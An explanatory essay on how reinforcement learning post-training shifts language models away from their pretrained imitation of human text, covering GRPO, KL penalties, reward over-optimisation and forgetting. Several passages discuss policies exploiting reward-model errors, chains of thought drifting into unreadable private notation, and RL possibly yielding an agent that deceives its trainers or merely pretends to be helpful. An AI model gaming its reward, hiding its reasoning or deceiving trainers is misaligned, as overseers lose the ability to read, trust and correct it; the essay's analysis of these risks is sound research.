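# How Far Reinforcement Learning Moves Language Models from Their Pretrained Imitation of Human Text

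## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the meanings of distance

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. During pretraining, it learns to imitate human writing by predicting documents, most of which people wrote. Developers then turn it into an assistant during post-training. A growing share of this work is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces responses and a score determines which of them become more likely. Because the score depends on the result, RL can reinforce text that no person would have written. Researchers disagree about how far RL moves a model away from imitating human text, partly because they have measured different things.

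### Next-token prediction

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position in a training document the network outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure compares this forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty at that position, called the loss, is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

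The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives it a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly. *RLP* (2025) traces next-token prediction back to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as the standard pretraining objective.

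Suppose a phrase appears many times in the training text, and 70% of writers continue it with one word and 30% with another. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. If the model put all its probability on the more common word, the average loss would be infinite, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of the actual word approaches zero. Training on prediction therefore pushes a model to match the whole distribution of what people write, including their mistakes and minority habits, rather than pick the best continuation. Multiplying the token probabilities gives a probability for any complete text. The resulting distribution over texts is the imitation prior, and a model with no further training is a base model.

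Base models treat an instruction as text to complete rather than a command to carry out, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responds to an unfinished sentence asking for the president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

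Predicting text well requires more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires knowing how to multiply. The researchers also had the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Completing the story sensibly requires some representation of what each character wants and knows. The paper calls the characters that a model learns to simulate personas, and its "persona selection model" is the hypothesis that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. If a finished AI system resembles a person in more than vocabulary, the resemblance most likely comes from this learned ability to simulate characters.

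### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on instructions paired with the responses that developers want. SFT is still imitation, but not always of people, so a model can start to move away from human text before any RL. For example, the 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for one version of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, draw on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

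Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its responses instead of on example answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. Researchers call the language model being trained a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the recipe famous in 2022. People preferred its answers to those of much larger base models that relied on prompts alone. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and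 adjusts the policy directly from pairs of better and worse responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive number if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. This works for mathematics and any other task where a program can check for success, such as writing code that must pass tests. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of RL on a small budget, Verma (2026) describes SFT as teaching form, preference tuning as teaching taste, and RLVR as teaching judgement.

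Olmo 3's developers published its whole training pipeline, which gives a sense of the size of each phase. The 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 100 billion in midtraining, the phase that followed. The reasoning version then went through SFT, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and RL on about 105,000 prompts with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Prompts and tokens are not comparable units, since the model generates several responses to each prompt and some of them are long. Comparing a base model with a finished one cannot isolate the effect of RL, because SFT and preference tuning come in between. The RL-Zero models in the *Olmo 3* (2025) release are useful to researchers because their developers ran RL directly on the base model. The boundary between the phases is also less firm than it was, and *RLP* proposes an RL reward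 for use during pretraining.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reduces reinforcement learning to a loop of sampling responses to a prompt, scoring them, and adjusting the weights so that the higher-scoring responses become more likely.

Take a single mathematics problem. The policy writes eight responses, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. A checker gives 1 to the two that reach the right answer and 0 to the other six. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, then compares each score with the rest of the group. *RePO* (2025) gives the formula:

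advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response receives an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, by amounts that depend on the advantage. The updated policy then generates responses to new prompts, and the process repeats. If all eight responses had been correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the problem would have provided no training signal.

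GRPO assigns credit crudely. It applies one advantage to every token of a response, as *FIPO* (2026) explains, so the decisive line of a proof and a pointless detour on the way to it both receive +1.73. Next-token prediction gives the model a thousand corrections from a thousand-token document, each towards a token that the writer chose, whereas GRPO gives it a single number for a thousand-token response that it wrote itself. Lambert notes that RLHF also shows a model which kinds of response to avoid, while instruction tuning only shows it text to reproduce.

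A checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same mark to a solution in textbook prose and to one in private shorthand. Such a reward neither favours nor penalises human-like writing in itself, so any push away from it has to come from whichever outputs happen to earn reward. A reward model trained on human preferences is an intermediate case, because it reflects human judgements about what people like to read, which can differ a good deal from what they would write.

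RL begins from the imitation prior, because the policy can only earn reward for responses that it samples. Clay and colleagues tested this with a toy task in which they rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation, the one comparing life to a box of chocolates, and gave nothing for near misses. RL raised the share of samples in which Alibaba's Qwen2-7B produced the quotation from 3.52% to 99.9%. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, and RL left it at zero. Partial credit for near misses helped a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which already produced the quotation in about 0.5% of samples. RL raised that rate to nearly 50% with partial credit, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward.

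### Five senses of distance

The most direct way to measure how far a model has moved from its base model is to give both the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens at each position. Researchers summarise the difference with the KL divergence or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and never exceeds 0.69. Small differences at single tokens can add up to a large difference over a long response.

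Distance can also mean change inside the network, in its weights or in the internal states it computes while reading. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows why this needs separate treatment. He asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states could tell the two kinds of text apart well, but the models' own answers could not. On average, post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′, a standard measure of sensitivity, by 0.34. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. In both cases the main change was in how the model used what it already represented. RL may not have caused these changes, however, since in the two models with published checkpoints for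 every stage, the change on the authorship task came during SFT.

Coverage is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a given number of attempts, and researchers usually measure it with pass@k. Coverage can stay the same even when the probabilities of particular outputs change a lot. For example, RL made the film quotation 28 times more likely in Qwen2-7B, but a hundred independent samples from the model before RL would have had about a 97% chance of including it at least once.

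A model might instead acquire a strategy that the base model did not use, such as checking an answer by substituting it back into the equation. Such a strategy may not increase coverage, because it may lead only to answers the base model could already produce. Coverage may also grow without a new strategy if the model chains together enough familiar steps. Evidence of a new strategy is also harder to collect, because researchers can show only that the strategy was absent from the samples they drew from the base model.

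A model's distance from people is different from its distance from its base model. Training on good records of human behaviour could in principle move a model away from its base and closer to people.

*Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), shows that small changes to a model's forecasts can have a large effect on its accuracy. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR versions of it on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The forecasts had barely moved at more than 98% of token positions in one version, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% in the other, DAPO, which allows larger updates. The team then had the base model write solutions, but substituted the SimpleRL model's token at points where the two forecasts differed sharply. Changing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from around 8% to over 25%, which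 matched the SimpleRL model. Putting about 29 base-model tokens into the SimpleRL model's responses lowered accuracy back to 8%.

RL appears to have barely changed the model when measured by altered tokens, but to have tripled its ability when measured by exam results. SFT on the same base model altered far more positions, so by the first measure imitation moved the model further than RL did. The Qwen team concludes that the base model could already reach the better lines of reasoning. That is plausible, since the base model wrote about 96% of each successful mixture. But the trained model supplied the choices that mattered, and the experiment doesn't show how often the base model would have made them on its own.

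### Three parts of human-likeness

"Human-like" covers at least three properties that a model could lose separately. The simplest is behaving as people do, with the same choices and the same errors. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measures this by how well a model predicts the responses of individual participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models do worse than their base models.

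Distance can also mean that a model stops reasoning in language people can read. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing in the reward keeps that reasoning legible. Researchers worry that it could become "neuralese", a private notation that helps the model but means nothing to a human reader. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their hypothesis rules this out. The text should stay readable if a model treats its chain of thought as the thinking of a human-like character, but the model may instead treat it as mere computation.

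The last meaning of distance concerns whether a model's conduct can be explained by motives that people would recognise, such as ambition, resentment or a wish to please, which are all common in the training text, or only by a goal with no human counterpart. Marks and colleagues note that RL can produce goal-directed behaviour that owes nothing to human characters, since networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without any human games. A language model is in a very different position because it starts with many human characters to draw on.

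A model could lose some of these properties and keep others. It could make choices no person would make, yet explain them in clear English. Or it could write pages of unreadable reasoning out of a familiar human desire to please whoever is grading it. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training will generally make models less similar to the base models they started from. How far RL has already moved models in each of the five senses is a separate question from whether more RL will reduce the likeness to people that they gained from learning to predict text.

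## The KL penalty and what it guarantees

Developers can limit how far RL moves a policy by charging it for departing from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before RL began. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard objective for reasoning models, which training tries to make as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

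For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over responses sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The penalty subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward, so at β = 0.1 each nat cancels 0.1 of reward. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing* gives +1 for a correct response and −1 for a wrong one, a gap twice as wide as with rewards of 1 and 0, so the same β restrains the policy half as much.

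Because token probabilities multiply, the log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens, and a training program can apply the charge token by token. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which uses GRPO to make models unlearn material, estimates the charge at each token as

ratio − log(ratio) − 1, where ratio = reference probability / policy probability

This quantity is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Its average over the tokens that the policy samples equals the KL divergence.

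The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the pretrained base model as the reference, so the penalty applies to any movement away from the imitation prior. The usual RLHF recipe uses a model that has already been through SFT, so the penalty doesn't count the changes SFT made.

### The policy that the objective favours

A few lines of algebra give the best possible policy. For one prompt, write p(y) for the policy's probability of response y, q(y) for the reference's probability and r(y) for the reward. The objective is

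Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)]

Taking −β outside both sums gives

−β Σ p(y) { log[p(y) / q(y)] − r(y)/β }

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms inside the braces combine into one:

−β Σ p(y) log{ p(y) / [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)] }

The quantity in square brackets would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1. Let Z be their actual sum, and divide by it to define

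p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(p, p\*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore largest when the policy equals p\*. The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

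Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and only C is correct and earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the multiplier for C is exp(2), about 7.4, which raises C's probability to 6.9% and puts the policy 0.08 nats from the base model. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, which raises C's probability to 99.6% and puts the policy 4.6 nats away. Moving all the probability to C would put the policy log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, from the base model. The penalty for that would be 2.3 at β = 0.5, which is more than the reward of 1, but only 0.46 at β = 0.1. A and B earn the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of 70 to 29 in both cases.

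If the base model had given C a probability of exactly zero, C would have stayed at zero at any β, because zero times a large number is still zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect in training. If a correct response has a probability of one in a million, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would produce it 99.8% of the time, but 10,000 samples from the base model have a 99% chance of missing it. RL would then have nothing to reinforce, as with the film quotation in Qwen3-8B.

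When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy cannot make any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. A looser limit holds even if training stops short of the optimum, as long as the policy scores higher than the reference on the full objective. The reference has no KL penalty, so the policy's average reward must exceed the reference's by more than the policy's penalty. That difference in reward is at most 1, so the policy's KL divergence from the reference, averaged over the training prompts, is less than 1/β nats. The limit is 10 nats at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which rules out very little.

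### The update as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for the optimum as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example, a correct answer counts as evidence of about 7 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

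The Bayesian interpretation is most exact when the reward is a log probability. Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimal policy, p\*, is then the base model's posterior distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. The last line of the derivation shows that maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(p, p\*), so training searches for the version of the network closest to that posterior. Statisticians call this search variational inference.

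Without the penalty, if one response scores highest, the optimal policy gives it all the probability. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, any probability placed on the second-best response would still lower the expected reward. They cite losses of fluency and variety in earlier RL work on translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue.

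A pass-or-fail reward behaves a little differently because many responses can tie for the highest score. Suppose B and C are both correct in the example. With a very small penalty, the optimal policy gives B about 97% and C about 3%, the same ratio as in the base model. With no penalty, policies that always answer B or always answer C score just as well. The objective then doesn't favor the base model's mixture, and which correct answers remain depends on chance events in training.

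Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or mathematics, where people may need only the best answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor. Their argument about the unpenalised objective concerns its optimum, though, and a real run starts at the base model and stops after a finite number of steps. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how much variety a particular run will lose.

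Korbak and colleagues also argue that calling the method RL obscures why it works. RL without the penalty degenerates, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence from a target distribution and is not equivalent to RL, gets comparable results. They conclude that the benefit comes from matching a target distribution. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, applies the idea to pretraining, training models to imitate internet text labelled with scores for how well it fits human preferences. Using feedback from the start tended to work better than adding it only during fine-tuning.

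The 2022 paper describes several limits of the theory. There may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the ideal posterior. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. The Bayesian account also offers little help in choosing training settings, and it does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

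### How much a few nats can change

A small KL divergence can accompany a large change in behaviour. Making a one-in-a-million response nearly certain produces a KL divergence of about log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the response is a chain of thought 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0014 nats per token, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on a training graph.

Averaging over prompts can hide a change in the same way. If a model behaved exactly as before on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000, but on the last one switched to a response that previously had a one-in-a-million probability, its average divergence would be 0.0014 nats per response.

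A large divergence can also come from a trivial change. If the reference has 1,000 equally likely ways to open a reply and the policy always uses the same one, the divergence is 6.9 nats. That is more than in the example, where the probability of the correct answer rose from 1% to 99.6%.

Best-of-n sampling helps to put these numbers in proportion. The model writes n responses and a scorer keeps the best one, so the outputs change while the weights stay the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the resulting divergence as

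log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. The true divergence can be well below this bound when the model has only a few possible answers. In the example with A, B and C, picking the best of 100 samples finds C about 63% of the time, and the true divergence is 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 3.6.

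Someone could therefore get a divergence of a few nats by sampling repeatedly from the untouched model and keeping the best output. But equal divergences do not imply equal amounts of selection. Gao and colleagues found that RL raised the KL divergence far more than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain in reward. They advise against using KL to compare methods, because some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting reward, while small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

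### Why researchers introduced the penalty, and what it failed to prevent

The penalty came into RLHF for practical reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues, they subtracted β × log(policy probability / reference probability) from the reward of each response. They wanted to preserve variety and keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, people judged only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

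They also trained a model without the KL penalty, rewarding it only for positive sentiment. It continued a sentence about a woman's love with "These These These sound flowed instantly", followed by a string of repeated adverbs. Its second continuation of the same sentence began with the same words. The text evidently scored well with a sentiment classifier, although no person would have written it.

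With the penalty in place, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when rewarding vivid description and 10 nats when rewarding positive sentiment. The continuations were only 24 tokens long, so these targets equaled 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, hundreds of times the rate in the 10,000-token case above. The text still read as ordinary fiction. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences, so the researchers adjusted β during training to reach the target.

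Even so, the penalty did not keep behaviour close to the base model's. In summarisation, the RL-trained models learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copies made up 71% of the sentences they wrote about Reddit posts and 98% of those about news articles, while the base model had copied only some of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suggest RL reinforced copying because copied sentences were usually accurate.

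A more disturbing example came from a programming error that reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Together, the reversals trained the model to produce the text that people would rate lowest while staying close to natural language. The human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The penalty kept its output fluent throughout, but the base model could produce plenty of human-like text that the raters would hate.

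Gao and colleagues measured how RL goes wrong when the reward is imperfect. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then trained policies against the proxies and tracked how the true reward changed.

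The true reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, and with constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gain in true reward followed

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- RL: d × (a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the entire gain is lost at four times the peak's KL. The researchers chose this curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data weakened the decline. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

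The penalty did not improve this curve. Policies trained with different values of β had the same true reward at the same divergence, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their true reward also came from a neural network that stood in for human judges and was trained much like the proxies.

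Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same shape in DPO-family methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The RL formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

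### Whether the penalty makes RLHF a form of conditioning

If the optimal policy is a posterior, an RLHF model may still be a predictor of human text, now conditioned on an assumption about that text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what would appear in its data, and a prompt as evidence about the situation. On their hypothesis, RLHF adds further evidence, such as that the author is helpful, without the developers having to write it down.

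The hypothesis matters for safety because developers could hope to make a predictor safe by choosing what it predicts. That would not help if RL instead produces an agent that pursues reward or some other goal, possibly by deceiving its trainers.

Hubinger and colleagues write that if the theory of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to ensure that the conditioning hypothesis is true. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

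The algebra supports the claim only for the optimal policy, and training often stops short of it. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in one case where they knew the reward function and could estimate the optimal policy by reweighting many samples from the base model. After 2 million training continuations, the length of their main runs, a significant gap remained between the trained policy and the optimal one, though more training largely closed it. They could make the comparison only at moderate KL divergences, because at larger ones the base model almost never produces the responses that the optimal policy would favour.

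Hubinger and colleagues point to mode collapse as further evidence of a gap. Models trained with RL often settle on one successful kind of response and stop producing others that are equally good, which the optimal policy would not do. However, the optimal policy can also lose some variety when rewards differ slightly, so even a faithful Bayesian update on a noisy reward model can produce a narrow policy. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1. At that setting, if one response scores a tenth of a standard deviation above another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(3.3), or about 28.

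Even if a policy reached the optimum exactly, the formula would fix only the probabilities of its responses to the training prompts. It would not determine how the network computes them or what it does with other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way the computation could change without necessarily changing the outputs on the training prompts. The model first predicts a helpful agent, and training then discards everything about that agent except the machinery it uses to pursue goals. They suggest mixing further pretraining into RL, as well as using a KL penalty, so that the model must remain able to predict text in general.

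The evidence that RLHF supplies can also be ambiguous. A reward for helpfulness is equally consistent with "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues propose either using the log of a probability as the reward, which at least makes the condition explicit, or bounding the reward to limit the size of the update.

Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that the text stays typical of what people write. A model conditioned on a one-in-a-million event is still consistent with its prior, even though the prior would almost never produce that event. If the prior gives a small probability to nonsense that the reward model scores very highly, a strong enough update will select it.

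### The penalty in training for reasoning

Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty apply only partly to RLVR. An answer checker ignores the style of the working, so the policy cannot drift out of the range in which the score is valid, although it may still find loopholes in weak tests. The task also does not require coherent prose. The remaining reason is to preserve variety and general ability, which developers have to weigh against the policy's freedom to find better ways of reasoning.

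Published recipes differ on whether to include the KL penalty. It remains common in research papers. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing* and *Beyond Normalization* both include it in their basic objective, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses it to keep the model from moving too far from a frozen copy of the original. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model that brought RLVR to wide attention in early 2025, also used GRPO with a KL term. DAPO, the method behind one of the two models in the Qwen team's token-swapping experiment, dropped the term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning should be free to move well away from its starting point. Olmo 3's developers left it out too. Without the penalty, the objective no longer directly favours text the base model would have written.

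Researchers have also weakened the penalty selectively. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) multiplies the penalty at each token by a measure of the pretrained model's certainty, so the policy is penalized most for contradicting confident predictions and can explore more freely where the pretrained model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty when the researchers trained small models to add numbers. The paper acknowledges that the method does not help where the pretrained model is confidently wrong. Addition is also very different from the tasks on which companies train large models.

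Another approach keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, so the penalty starts again from zero. *FABSVer* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems and check their own answers, did this at steps 273, 546 and 819. Each time, the measured KL fell to about zero and the reward kept rising. With a fixed reference, the KL levelled off and progress slowed. The version with resets finished with higher rewards at all three model sizes tested.

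The formula for the optimum shows how far resets can take a model. The first round multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β), and the second multiplies the result by the same factor again. After i rounds, the original probabilities have been multiplied by exp(i × reward/β), just as they would be in a single run with a penalty of β/i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out this equivalence, which assumes that every round reaches its optimum.

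In the example with answers A, B and C, five rounds at β = 0.5 end where one run at β = 0.1 would:

| Round | Probability of C | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 96.8% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

The KL divergence measured by the penalty never exceeds 0.42 nats, yet the policy ends up 4.56 nats from the base model. In the last round, the policy barely moves from its reference, so a developer who looked only at its distance from that reference would think the model had hardly changed.

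*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* also compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and reduced the penalty coefficient to β/i in round i. In theory, the two methods have the same optimum in every round. In RLHF experiments, the schedule did better than a constant penalty, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a fresh reference keeps the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, while a weaker penalty toward the original reference does not. If the two methods do share an optimum, at least one of them did not reach it in these experiments. The result also complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty amounts to early stopping, because here the choice of reference changed the quality of the final policy.

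## What limits the change when there is no penalty

Even without a KL penalty, a policy may stay near its starting point because it learns only from its own responses, most RL algorithms limit the size of each update, and the score for a response carries very little information.

### Learning from its own samples

On-policy RL can only reinforce responses the model has just produced, so each update shifts probability among things the model already writes. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of whatever its dataset contains, even text the model was unlikely to write.

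In the earlier example, answers B and C are both correct, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.29 and 0.01. Discarding the wrong answer raises C's probability to 0.033 and moves the policy log(1/0.30), or 1.2 nats, from the base model. This is the smallest move that makes the policy always right. Fine-tuning on a dataset that always answers C would also teach the model to be right every time, but would move it 4.6 nats.

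Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove the general result for pass-or-fail rewards in *RL's Razor*. Discarding a model's wrong responses gives the policy closest to the original model that is always correct, and repeatedly refitting the model to its own correct responses leads to the closest such policy that it can represent. They call RL's tendency to find nearby solutions "RL's razor".

The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometry, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that the model fits its correct responses almost exactly in each round, whereas real training takes small gradient steps. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable number per answer, an ordinary gradient step would raise B's number 29 times as fast as C's, because B is 29 times as likely. C's probability would end up below 3.3%. Staying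 close to the base model in KL divergence does little to protect rare correct answers like C, because losing them hardly changes the divergence. A policy that always answered B would be only 1.24 nats from the base model.

A policy that succeeds only some of the time can stay closer still. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) defines the closest policy with any given success rate. If the base model succeeds with probability p and the trained one with probability s, the smallest possible divergence is

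s × log(s/p) + (1 − s) × log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

Raising the success rate from 30% to 90% requires moving the model at least 0.79 nats, regardless of response length. The same paper proves that training a model on its own samples does not by itself keep the change to this minimum. In on-policy self-distillation, for example, a model learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that has extra context, and this training moves it further than the gain in success requires.

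Clipping limits individual updates. It uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops moving the policy further in the same direction. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, even without a KL penalty, clipping keeps the KL divergence of a small update within a limit proportional to the square of the range's width.

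Clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't cap the total distance, because the limit resets with every update, as the KL penalty does when developers keep resetting the reference. A token whose probability rose by 20% with each update would go from one in a million to near certainty in about 76 updates.

### Forgetting under RL and fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. The researchers trained some copies with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and others with SFT on the same prompts. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and from OpenAI's GPT-4o for chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, following instructions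 and programming. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and forgetting.

RL raised accuracy on the new task while barely changing scores on old ones. SFT reached similar accuracy but lost old abilities, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop in those abilities. On the chemistry task, SFT showed the same trade-off at 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

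To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a much smaller network that they could train hundreds of times. They taught it to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could reach perfect accuracy in many ways. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

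The KL divergence in this result is averaged over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty and the proof use an average over the trained model's outputs. In the small network, the trained-model average predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%.

On the digit task, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when it used the fully correct set of labels closest to the network's original outputs. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. On the chemistry task, a simple RL method that learned only from correct samples behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which learned from fixed examples of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. RL's advantage came from training on the model's own samples, and penalising mistakes contributed little.

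The comparison probably makes RL's effect look smaller than it is, though. DeepSeek-R1 writes long, distinctive chains of reasoning, so a 3-billion-parameter chat model had to change a lot to imitate it. The starting model had also already gone through post-training, so the experiment measured distance from an assistant rather than from the imitation prior. It shows that RL moves a model less than copying a very different model does, but not that RL moves a model only a little.

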